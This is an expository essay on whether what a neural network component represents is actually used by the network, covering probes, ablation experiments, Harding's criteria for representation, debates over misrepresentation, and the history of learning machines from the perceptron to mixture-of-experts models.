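# Whether what one part of a neural network represents can be tied to what the whole network does

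## What does it mean for a network to use what one part represents?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many simple units arranged in layers. It gets its rules from training rather than from programmers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units in small steps until the outputs score well on many examples. A large language model has billions of these connections. After training, researchers can read every number inside the network, but they need experiments to find out what any of them is for.

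Much of that experimental work concludes that one part of the network represents something. For example, a group of units might represent whether a noun is plural or what a character in a story believes. The evidence usually begins with a correlation between the part's activity and the property, which doesn't show whether the rest of the network relies on the part. Information in one part counts as used when the network's later processing depends on it as that information, and the phrase "as that information" is the source of most of the difficulty.

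### The parts of a network

A neuron, the smallest unit, multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight set by training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer's activation is the list of its neurons' activations, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier layer as its input.

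Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For example, in "the man with the children waves", a head at "waves" may give most of its weight to the position of "man" and add information from there to the stream at "waves". Blocks of ordinary neurons then work on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

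A component is any local part of a network that a researcher can measure or alter, and it need not be a single neuron. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons are a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the neurons. The point's position along a direction is a single number, which may rise and fall with one concept even when no single neuron does. Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions are called SAE features. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a well-known case in which Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. When they held the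 feature at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even described itself as the bridge.

A cognitive function here means a capacity that can be described without mentioning the hardware, such as parsing a sentence, working out what another person believes or holding a plan in mind. A function is localised if a component much smaller than the whole system carries the information the function needs, and altering that component alone alters the function while mostly sparing others. Such claims are modelled on brain research. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point to the fusiform face area, a patch of the human visual system. Electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition while leaving other visual abilities intact. They also warn against expecting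 every function to be localised this neatly, since many functions may share a group of neurons, and a single function may need several such groups.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network that receives coloured shapes. It has two inputs: the shape s, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and the colour c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Three hidden units, meaning neurons between the input and the output, copy these values:

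h1 = s, h2 = c, h3 = s.

The answer is the sign of 0.5h1 + 0.5h3. On all four possible inputs the network reports the shape correctly.

An observer can always tell the colour from h2. The table shows what happens to the answer when an experimenter deletes a unit by setting it to zero (the simplest form of ablation) or reverses it by flipping its sign.

| Change | 0.5h1 + 0.5h3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
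| None | s | Correct |
| Delete or reverse h2 | s | Correct |
| Delete h1 | 0.5s | Correct |
| Reverse h1 | 0 | None (a tie) |
| Delete h1 and h3 | 0 | None (a tie) |
| Reverse h1 and h3 | −s | Wrong on every input |

The network uses the shape in h1 but not the colour in h2, even though the colour is perfectly decodable. Yet deleting h1 changes no answer, because h3 carries the same information and half the sum has the same sign as the whole. An experimenter who deleted the units one at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. The experimenter could distinguish h1 from h2 only by reversing a unit or by treating h1 and h3 together.

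The network also shows why components need not be neurons. If we write the three activations as a list (h1, h2, h3), changing the shape moves the list along the direction (1, 0, 1), and changing the colour moves it along (0, 1, 0). The natural component for shape is the direction (1, 0, 1), which is spread over two units, and reversing h1 and h3 together reverses the activations along that direction.

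### Carrying information, being usable and being used

Baker, Lange and their co-authors separate four aspects that the word "representation" tends to combine. An internal state carries information when it depends statistically on some feature of the world. The information is useful when it bears on the system's goals. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for food, but useful if the rat needs to find a good place to climb out. The state has a usable format when later stages of the system could extract the information, and it is used when it causally affects what those stages do.

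In the toy network, h2 carries information about colour in a very easily read format, but colour has no bearing on the task and nothing downstream responds to it. Information can also be relevant to a task but hard to read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing before a simple decoder can pick it out. The toy network would have the same problem if one hidden unit held the product of shape and colour, s × c, and another held c. Together the two units would determine the shape, since multiplying them gives s. But no weighted sum of them has the right sign on all four inputs, so an output unit that can only add and take signs could never output the shape, even though the task requires it.

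Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to define three levels at which people speak of representations. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information. Any non-constant function of the input qualifies, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word this way. This lets them study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling a philosophical argument, but it does little to narrow down what a state represents. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it represents all three.

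Level 2 also requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. In a typical Level 2 experiment, researchers train a simple decoder on the activations and report how well it does. Such results support what philosophers of science call "how possibly" explanations, which show that the network could be doing the task this way. They depend on the researcher's assumptions about what the task is and what the rest of the system can decode, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle disputes about either. Whether the colour unit h2 is useful, for example, depends on the task. It holds nothing useful for naming shapes, but someone who wants to retrain the network to name colours can use it with only a new set of output weights, with 1 on h2 and 0 on the other two units.

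Level 3 counts a state as a representation only if it plays a causal part in behaviour. In one example, a person watches a field of moving dots and judges the overall direction. Many states in the nervous system carry the direction of single dots or clusters, and all of them could contribute to the judgement, but Level 3 counts only those that do. One reason neuroscientists say that a region called MT represents motion is that interfering with it changes a monkey's decisions on similar tasks. A drawback of this stricter standard is that it excludes states that do nothing yet but will later. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has a stored pattern that will start to do something as they learn the language.

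Baker and colleagues say that the levels suit different projects and are not ranked. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, they also asked visitors at which level they think about representations and at which level they publish. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody did the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the pattern fits a common situation in which researchers want to know what a system uses but have evidence about what they themselves can decode.

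Their definition of the "user" supports the same point. It is deliberately minimal: the user is whatever process the representation feeds into and that performs the task at hand. This may be the whole system, a later stage inside it, or a third party such as a scientist with a measuring instrument. The colour in h2 has a user if one counts the researcher who reads it, but it has no user within the network.

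### Three criteria and a test for each

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into experiments. Harding considers a system that performs a task, defined as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Harding splits the system into an upstream part, which turns an input into a list of activations, and a downstream part, which turns those activations into an output. The activations, taken over all the inputs, represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and they could, at least in principle, misrepresent it.

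Harding measures information in the standard way, as the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here Z is the property, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand (its entropy), and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left once h is known. If the four inputs to the toy network are equally likely, colour starts with one bit of uncertainty, h2 removes all of it, and h1 removes none. Researchers can't compute these quantities directly in a large network, so they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and test it on inputs held back from training. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't fall below H(Z | h), so a low error guarantees that the activations contain the information.

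The counterfactual test for use is whether the output would get worse if one reduced the information about the property, in whatever form the downstream part decodes it, and changed nothing else. Both conditions are hard to meet. Nobody knows how the downstream part decodes anything, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for it and requires the intervention to make every successful probe that plausibly resembles the downstream part less certain. In the toy network, deleting h1 does not count as removing shape from the hidden layer, because a probe that reads h3 remains as certain as before. The unchanged answers are therefore no evidence that shape goes unused. Deleting h1 and h3 together does count, and the answers disappear.

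The intervention must also leave everything else alone, because the same activations can carry several properties at once. Harding imagines BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children … at us". A researcher weakens the information about grammatical number (singular or plural), sees BERT lose its preference for "waves", and concludes that BERT was using that information. Unknown to the researcher, the intervention also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, and that alone could have produced the result. Harding therefore adds a control condition that probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention.

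In an earlier version of the paper, Harding required only that the output get worse. The revised version requires that it get worse "in an expected way", and Harding credits a referee with the example that shows why. Suppose a model must continue "the man with the children" and assigns 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the intervention has removed only information about grammatical number, the model should end up near 50% on each. If it moves instead to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may well be worse by the task's measure, but the model still treats the subject as singular, and the intervention has disrupted tense instead. In the toy network, deleting h1 and h3 produces a tie between square and circle, which is the kind of damage we should expect from removing information about shape.

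To test for misrepresentation, we start instead with a failure and see whether correcting the representation fixes it. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check, we change the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should now rate the sentence as more acceptable. We can do the same with the toy network. Suppose a fault sets h1 and h3 to −1 when the input is a square, and the network answers "circle". Resetting both to +1 restores the correct answer, so the units were misrepresenting the shape. If a fault flips h2, correcting it doesn't improve the answer. By this test, h2 never misrepresented the colour, because no later step uses it as information about colour.

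Harding offers these criteria as an ideal that real experiments approximate. No one can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, but the closer an experiment comes to doing so, the stronger the evidence it provides. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can combine in different ways, rather than as a definition.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

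Misrepresentation is the most disputed of the three criteria. The argument for it starts with the distinction in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) between information and representation. Information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true. A representation is meant to stand for something and can fail to do so. Something that only carries information, as smoke does about fire, therefore cannot misrepresent anything.

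Researchers want to explain the mistakes that networks make, and Baker and colleagues describe what is lost without a notion of error. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose the fusiform face area responds to a socket just as it does to a face. At Level 1, its activity is then a perfectly accurate sign of "a face or a socket", and nothing has gone wrong. To call the response a mistake, one has to add that the area's job is to find faces, which is a claim about the task. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a person wearing prism glasses that flip the view. The person's internal states carry as much information as before, but their hand reaches to the wrong side.

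*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small circuit that receives two shapes and two faces and answers yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ. One internal variable records whether the faces have the same expression. If both faces smile and an experimenter forces that variable to "different", the circuit gives the wrong answer, and the false value explains why. Misrepresentation is harder to establish in a trained network. Suppose a network behaves like this circuit except on one pair of unlike inputs, which it treats as alike. We could say that it misrepresents that pair, or we could describe it with a more complicated circuit that includes the exception, fits the network exactly and implies no error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may be preferable because it predicts more, or because some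 larger system treats the odd response as a fault and corrects it. They accept that attributing error to a network therefore depends on sometimes preferring the less exact description.

Yetman rejects the criterion. He takes four conditions to be jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances; and the state plays a role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He does not include error because he thinks accuracy or inaccuracy explains success or failure only in combination with the rest of the system. A driver with a correct map of Toronto who misaligns the compass will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well on them. He adds that knowledge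 seems to be a kind of representation and cannot be false.

The map examples show that a false representation need not cause failure and that a true one need not bring success. Harding's revised text already allows for this, saying that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The criterion requires only that error be possible, and the highway map meets it because the map can be wrong about the side streets. Yetman's objection does apply to the test, which looks for an improved output. The test would miss a false side street on the map of someone who never leaves the highway. For other purposes, the criterion may be unnecessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as conditions for counting a language model's internal states as beliefs, and finds Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant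 given these conditions.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. Under Harding's criteria, a component represents something in a particular task, such as shape in the task of naming shapes. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from anywhere in the city to anywhere else, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and that a verdict about one trip loses this generality. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the long argument over whether a language model's states can be about the world at all, so that experiments can start before it is settled.

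The two positions are closer than they look, because Yetman's account also refers to a task, though more broadly and less exactly. He has to say when behaviour is robust. He discusses a study in which McCoy and colleagues found that BERT tended to judge that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut works on common test sets but fails on sets designed to defeat it, so whether BERT's behaviour is robust depends on the task and the surroundings, as Yetman says himself. His objection is a practical reason to test a component on several tasks that require the same information, since a result from one task may owe more to the task than to the component.

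### Causal relevance and causal role

A component is causally relevant to an output if changing the component changes the output. Its causal role is how it helps produce the output, including what information it passes on, which later steps receive that information and what they do with it. Causal relevance is much easier to establish than causal role, but it is also much less informative.

A unit can affect every answer a network gives without carrying any information about the input. We can show this by adding a fourth unit, h4, to the toy network. This unit is always 1, and the network multiplies the sum by h4 before taking the sign. Deleting h4 wipes out every answer, and reversing its sign reverses every answer, as reversing h1 and h3 together does. Yet h4 has the same value for every input, so it carries no information about shape or anything else. A lesion study that ranked units by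 the damage their removal causes would still put h4 first, and researchers might mistakenly call it the shape unit.

Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". If every state between input and output is a representation merely because it affects the processing, calling something a representation explains nothing. A component can have an effect that doesn't depend on what it represents, just as a map can soak up spilled milk regardless of the streets it shows. Yetman therefore proposes looking at how behaviour changes when a component is damaged. If the component encodes parts of speech and the model uses that information to form sentences, the damage should cause problems with parts of speech. If the model instead begins to confuse dogs with horses, the component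 had some function, but not the one the researcher attributed to it.

Harding's requirement that output degrade in an expected way has the same purpose, and so does a contrast that Baker and colleagues draw between two interventions on a frog's brain. Cells in the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, respond to small dark moving spots and trigger the lunge for prey. A stroke there might change the lunge, and so might an electrical pulse that makes the frog hallucinate a worm. Both interventions show that the region is causally relevant to the lunge, but only the pulse works through what the region's activity represents.

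Failing to find relevance can also mislead, as h1 shows. Yetman calls such cases overdetermined and compares them to a house set alight by a grease fire and lightning at the same moment. The house would still have burned with only one of these causes, although both were at work. Unlike the fire, a network can be run repeatedly on the same input, with different parts disabled alone and in combination, to check for overdetermination.

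Two networks can agree on every answer and still differ in what their parts do. Suppose a second version of the toy network has the same three hidden units, but its answer is the sign of h1 alone. Its answers match the original's on all four inputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanism. "The answer comes from h1" is behaviourally faithful to both networks but describes only the second network's mechanism. However, they spell out explanatory faithfulness as a close match between the activations the explanation predicts and those the model produces, and here every activation is the same in both networks on every input. Observation alone, however complete,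 therefore cannot distinguish the networks. Deleting h1 can, because the original still gives answers without it and the second version does not.

Knowing what a component does can leave open what it represents. Experimenters have known for decades which cells drive the frog's lunge and which moving spots excite those cells. Whether the activity means "food" or "small moving object" is still disputed, because the two nearly always occur together in a pond and the frog behaves the same way on either reading. Baker and colleagues conclude that any answer depends on a hypothesis about the system's goals and what each part contributes to them.

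## In early learning machines, who decided what each part stood for?

The people who ran the first learning machines chose the machines' goal, whereas researchers who study a frog's brain have to guess at the frog's goals. They specified which outputs were right, and this determined what the outputs meant, but not what the parts between input and output stood for.

### Reward at the press of a button

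In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units with largely random connections, and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is one. He proposed to educate them with rewards and punishments. In one design, the machine starts with gaps in its table of instructions. When it reaches a gap, it picks a random action and enters it provisionally. A punishment signal from the trainer erases the provisional entries, and a reward signal makes them permanent. Turing trained such a machine until its organisation resembled that of the ACE, an electronic computer he had designed. The trainer decides what counts as good behaviour, but neither signal indicates which entry caused the behaviour.

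In 1951 Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student at Princeton, and Dean Edmonds, a physics student there, built the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC), a machine that learned from reward. It had about 40 randomly connected artificial synapses. Each had a knob that showed the probability that it would pass on an incoming signal. When a signal got through, a capacitor briefly stored a record of this and engaged a clutch. If the operator then pressed the reward button, a motor drove a chain that ran to all 40 synapses and adjusted those whose clutches were engaged.

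SNARC learned to solve a maze, with lights showing the position of a simulated rat. The operator could see when the rat reached the goal, but the machine adjusted its synapses based only on which ones had recently passed a signal. A synapse that had contributed nothing would therefore also have changed if it happened to be active just before the reward.

### The perceptron and its operator

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a hypothetical nervous system with three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to light on an artificial retina. Association units receive signals from sensory units scattered at random across the retina, and fire when the total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from many association units, and the response with the strongest input wins. Learning changes how strongly each association unit affects the responses.

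Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, argued that whatever such a system retains is a preference for one response over another, held in its connections, and not a coded picture of what it has seen. So nobody decides what an association unit stands for. Its inputs are wired at random, and it usually fires for many different patterns. The experimenter does decide what the responses stand for, and either "forces" the desired response to each pattern or rewards right responses and punishes wrong ones.

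*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explained how to train a real machine. The Mark I had 400 light sensors behind a camera lens, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit had a small motor that turned a potentiometer (an adjustable resistor), and the positions of the 512 potentiometers made up the machine's memory. In "forced learning", the operator presented a pattern, set the response units to 1 or 0 by hand, and let the motors run for up to a minute. In the error-correction method, the operator let the machine respond and then turned a switch beside each response unit that had the wrong value. This sent a voltage back to the association units that had contributed to the error, and their motors began to correct it. The operator checked every few seconds whether the response had changed.

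A response unit became the one for squares because an operator decided that it should come on for squares and corrected it whenever it didn't. In modern notation, the error-correction rule is:

w becomes w + η(t − y)x.

Here x is the list of inputs to a response unit, w is the list of weights on those inputs, and y is the output, which is 1 if the weighted sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The target t comes from outside the machine, and η sets the step size. Suppose w = (0.2, −0.4) and x = (1, 1). The weighted sum is −0.2, so y = 0. If the target is 1 and η is 0.5, the rule adds 0.5 to each weight, giving w = (0.7, 0.1). The sum is now 0.8, so y = 1, which matches the target. If the target had been 0, the original output would have been correct and the weights would have stayed the same, so whether an output of 0 is a mistake depends on the target.

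Rosenblatt (1962) called the source of these corrections the "reinforcement control system" and defined it as external to the perceptron. In hardware experiments, it was generally a human operator. The system needs both the pattern and the perceptron's response to correct errors. It needs only the pattern to impose a fixed classification regardless of the response, and only the response to reinforce every response.

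The trainer can choose the classes almost freely. Rosenblatt proved that for any way of sorting patterns into two classes, some perceptron can learn it. Such a perceptron could have an association unit for every possible pattern on the retina, with each unit's weight set to +1 or −1 as the trainer wishes. He also proved that error correction reaches a correct set of weights in finite time if one exists, as long as every pattern keeps reappearing. But the patterns constrain what carries over to new cases. In a thought experiment from 1958, the perceptron sees 1,000 random scatterings of dots, and the trainer arbitrarily makes one response correct for 500 of them and another for the rest. The perceptron can learn these responses, but it does no better than chance on new scatterings. If each class contains similar shapes, such as squares or circles, it can eventually do as well on new examples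 as on old ones.

In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Computer simulations gave him some grounds for this. He let the strengths of the association units decay over time, showed the simulated perceptron two dissimilar classes of pattern in random order, and reinforced every response, right or wrong. The perceptron came to answer 1 to one class and 0 to the other.

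The perceptron made this distinction without a teacher, but an observer still had to call one of the classes "squares", and could easily get the name wrong. According to Hay and colleagues, the Mark I could classify patterns by position, shape, size or frequency. If most of the squares had appeared on the left, a response to "left" would have looked like a response to "square".

### Adaline and the meter

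Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers at Stanford, built a learning machine they named Adaline, for "adaptive linear" (*Adaptive Switching Circuits*, 1960). The operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, each worth +1 or −1, and set one more switch to the desired output. The machine multiplied each of the 16 inputs and a constant by its own adjustable weight, then added up the results. The operator read the error from a meter and changed the weights by hand until the error was zero.

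The error here is the difference between the desired output and the weighted sum before any threshold. Suppose the desired output is +1 and the sum is 0.15. The error is 0.85, and the operator adjusts each weight to remove a seventeenth of it, adding 0.05 where the input is +1 and subtracting 0.05 where it is −1. The perceptron rule would have left the weights unchanged, because the sum already has the correct sign.

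Adaline's operator turned the sum into a category by reading a meter, since the machine had no device for doing so. In one experiment, Widrow and Hoff trained it on six patterns shaped like the letters T, G and F, with T at +60 on the dial, G at 0 and F at −60. The machine's output was a needle position, and only the operator's choice of scale connected that position with a letter.

Widrow and Hoff described adaptive systems in general as a "worker" and a "boss" who adjusts the worker. They noted that the adjustments required no thought, and they were developing magnetic devices to make them automatically. Such devices could remove the need to turn knobs by hand, but someone would still have to set the switch for the desired output.

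### What back-propagation left unassigned

The perceptron and Adaline each learned in only one layer of weights. The perceptron's connections from the retina to the association units stayed fixed, because the error-correction rule requires a target for each unit it trains. An operator knew which response was right but could not tell whether a given association unit should have fired. Research on neural networks then declined for a long time. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

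By then researchers had a practical way to train the layers in between. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, still starts with a target for every output unit. It then works backwards to calculate an error signal for each hidden unit. It multiplies each output unit's error by the weight from the hidden unit to that output, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's function. If an output is 0.4 too low, and we ignore the slopes, a hidden unit with a weight of 0.5 to that output receives a signal of +0.2 and should be more active on this input, while one with a weight of −0.5 receives −0.2 and should be less active.

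Nobody has chosen what either hidden unit should detect. One might come to respond to edges and the other to a mixture with no name, and the trainer has no reason to prefer either if the outputs are equally good. But training does shape hidden units by their effects on later layers. The colour unit h2 in the previous section's toy network has a weight of zero to the output. It would receive no error signal while that weight stayed at zero, so its colour information would persist without having been selected for anything.

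Some contemporaries thought back-propagation still needed too much information from outside the network. In *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (1987), Munro complained that it needs a "supervisor" to give each output unit detailed information about its error. Munro thought it much more realistic for the network to receive a single number rating its whole response. For example, a young animal that swallows food is rewarded when its hunger is satisfied, without a teacher.

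### Learning from rewards and from the next word

A reward is far less informative than a target. On a machine with eight response units, like the Mark I, a target specifies one of 256 possible responses. A reward only indicates how good the machine's response was, so the machine must try different responses to find a better one.

In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, Barto and Sutton (1981) described the associative search network, which they developed with Peter Brouwer. It links input patterns to output patterns, as earlier associative memories did, but no teacher provides the outputs. Its units vary their outputs partly at random, and each unit strengthens the tendencies that go with a rise in reward. Barto and Sutton took from A. Harry Klopf, a theorist of neural learning, the idea that every component should have its own goal. The designer then decides each component's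 goal, but not what its activity will stand for once it has learned to reach that goal.

Munro combined reward with back-propagation by using two networks. The lower one turns sensory input into a response. The upper one receives both the input and the response and learns to predict the reward. Once its predictions are good, back-propagation through the upper network computes how each output of the lower one should change to increase the predicted reward, so the detailed corrections now come from inside the machine.

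Munro tried this on a task with two inputs and two outputs, where one output should indicate whether both inputs were true and the other whether at least one was. The upper network needed 50,000 to 60,000 trials with random responses to find the best response to each combination of inputs. The lower network then learned to answer all four combinations correctly, although its outputs were not extreme enough to earn the full reward. When Munro added a third input that reversed the correct answers, the network still got one of the eight cases wrong after 300,000 trials. In both experiments, Munro chose the target responses and computed the reward from the distance between the network's response and the target, without giving the network the target itself.

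Targets can also come from the data. Widrow and Hoff had described a predictor whose error is the difference between its forecast of the next value in a series and the actual value. Jeffrey Elman applied the same principle to language in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman's network received simple sentences one word at a time and was trained to predict the next word. With each word, its hidden layer also received a copy of its own previous activations, which gave it some memory of earlier words. The codes for the words were arbitrary, so the code for "dog" was no more similar to the code for "cat" than to the code for "break".

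After training, Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word and grouped the words by the similarity of these averages. Nouns separated from verbs, and living things separated from objects within the nouns, although no one had labelled any of the nouns. The network plausibly needed such distinctions because different words follow nouns and verbs. But Elman himself recognised the groups as parts of speech, and the grouping alone does not show that the output layer used them in that form.

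### Dividing the work among modules

A trainer can also assign a job to a whole section of a network. John Hampshire and Alex Waibel (1989) built a speech recogniser from several smaller networks, each of which learned a different speaker's speech. They knew how the task was divided before training began, so they could already say what each smaller network was for.

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* (1990), let training decide which module does what. Several "expert" networks each produce an output, and a separate gating network decides how much each of them counts. With n experts, the overall output is

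y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + … + gₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its share. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The gating network computes a score sᵢ for each expert, and converts the scores into shares with the softmax function:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

During training, the experts compete for each example. The learning rule compares every expert's output with the target and works out how responsible each expert is for the example. Expert i's responsibility is proportional to

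gᵢ exp(−(target − yᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ sets how quickly responsibility falls off with error. Suppose the target is 1, two experts answer 0.8 and 0.2, each has a share of 0.5, and σ² is 0.1 for both. The first expert then has about 95% of the responsibility and the second about 5%. The rule moves the shares towards these figures. It also corrects each expert in proportion to its error times its responsibility, which comes to about 0.19 for the first expert and 0.04 for the second. The expert that was already closer receives about five times the correction, so a small early lead on one kind of example can grow into a specialism.

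Jacobs and Jordan tested the system on a simulated retina that showed one of nine objects in one of nine places. An extra input specified whether to report what the object was or where it was. One expert had 36 hidden units, another had 18, and the third had none. An expert without hidden units can only classify by weighted sums of its inputs, which is enough for the "where" task with these images. In every simulation, the "where" task went to the expert without hidden units and the "what" task to one of the others.

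Competition among the experts, rather than the experimenters, assigned the "where" task to the simplest expert. The architecture leaves little doubt that the system used that expert, because when the gate gives one expert a share close to 1, the overall output is almost entirely that expert's output. But the competition decided only which expert did each task. The experimenters had drawn the line between the two tasks, and the gating network received only the task signal, not the image. The nine output units had no fixed meaning, since the same unit stood for an object in one task and a place in the other.

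In a second experiment, the system determined more of the division itself. The task was to move a simulated robot arm along a set path while it carried various loads. The gating network received a label for each load, such as A or B, but not its mass. The system still assigned loads from different mass categories, such as light, medium and heavy, to different experts. This may be because loads of similar mass need similar forces, so an expert that had learned to handle one was already nearly right for the others.

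*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) returns to naming the parts in advance, this time in a language model. The model has four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modelled on networks in the human brain. Training first uses a small set of examples to specialise each expert in its domain, then trains the routing between experts, and finally trains the whole model. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed an expert, performance fell substantially on benchmarks that needed its domain. This is better evidence of what the experts do than their names are, because later training could have changed their roles. But it only shows that the assigned roles lasted in a model designed to have them. Ordinary language models may develop specialised parts that nobody assigned.

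### Does the meaning belong to the trainer?

The philosopher Mark Bickhard has long argued that a state can correspond to something in the world without representing it for the system that has the state. Someone who can see both the square and the lamp can say that the lamp stands for squares, but the machine has access only to the lamp. Bickhard therefore requires that a system be able to detect, at least sometimes, that its own representation is wrong. On this view, the states of a trained network have meaning for the trainer but not for the network.

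The designers of the early machines seem to have decided what the outputs stood for. If Widrow and Hoff had printed "F" at +60 on the dial and "T" at −60, the trained Adaline would have been wrong about every T and F with the same weights.

What hidden units represent is harder to dismiss as the trainer's choice. The trainer of the toy network can swap the words "square" and "circle", but the output will still depend on the shape units h1 and h3 and not on the colour unit h2. Later layers are users of the hidden units in Baker and colleagues' sense, whether or not anyone is observing the network.

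This reply shows that the distinction matters inside the network, but it doesn't supply a standard of correctness. When a fault makes h1 and h3 misrepresent a square, the output unit processes the false values just as it would true ones. The answer is a mistake only relative to the task, which the trainer set. The objection therefore stands on this point, at least for a network that receives no feedback and whose weights no longer change.

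One could try to answer Bickhard's objection by putting the supervisor inside the machine. Rosenblatt remarked that the reinforcement control system might be built into the same physical mechanism as the perceptron. The upper network in Munro's scheme comes closer to what Bickhard asks for. During training, the machine compares the reward it predicted with the reward it receives and corrects itself, so it can detect some of its own errors. Whether this is enough depends on whether the reward has to matter to the machine, as food matters to a hungry animal. In Munro's scheme, the reward was a number defined by an experimenter.

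Researchers can study how a network uses a hidden unit without settling that question. They can change the unit to test whether later layers depend on it, and on which of its distinctions. That dependence is a fact about the network, but back-propagation doesn't name the hidden units it produces. Researchers usually name them afterwards, often with the help of a probe, a separate model trained to read hidden activity using labels from outside the network.

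## Does reading information from a component show that the network uses it?

A successful probe shows that a component contains information about a property in a form the probe can read, but not that any later layer uses that information. Since 2020, researchers have found many cases in which no later layer seems to use it.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model represents the tense of a sentence. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the layer's activations for each one as a list of numbers h. The next step is to label every sentence, with 1 if its main verb is in the past tense and 0 if it isn't. The researcher then fits a formula that turns activations into a probability:

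p = σ(w·h + b).

The list w contains one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the past-tense sentences and close to 0 for the rest. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used for fitting. These should contain different verbs, because otherwise the probe could succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

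A colour probe for the toy network from the first section could have weights w = (0, 4, 0) and bias b = 0. A red shape has h2 = 1, so p = σ(4), or about 0.98. A blue shape has h2 = −1, so p is about 0.02. The probe classifies every input correctly, although the network's answer never depends on h2.

Alain and Bengio (2016) named linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the class of the object in the picture. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the output, with almost no increases along the way.

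### What a high score establishes

The error falls because deeper layers hold information about the picture in a format that a linear probe can use more easily, not because they hold more of it. Each layer computes its activations from the previous ones, so it can lose information about the class but never gain any. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference in format with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. A linear probe's score therefore measures how much of a property a weighted sum can extract from a layer, which is close to what Baker and colleagues mean by a usable format.

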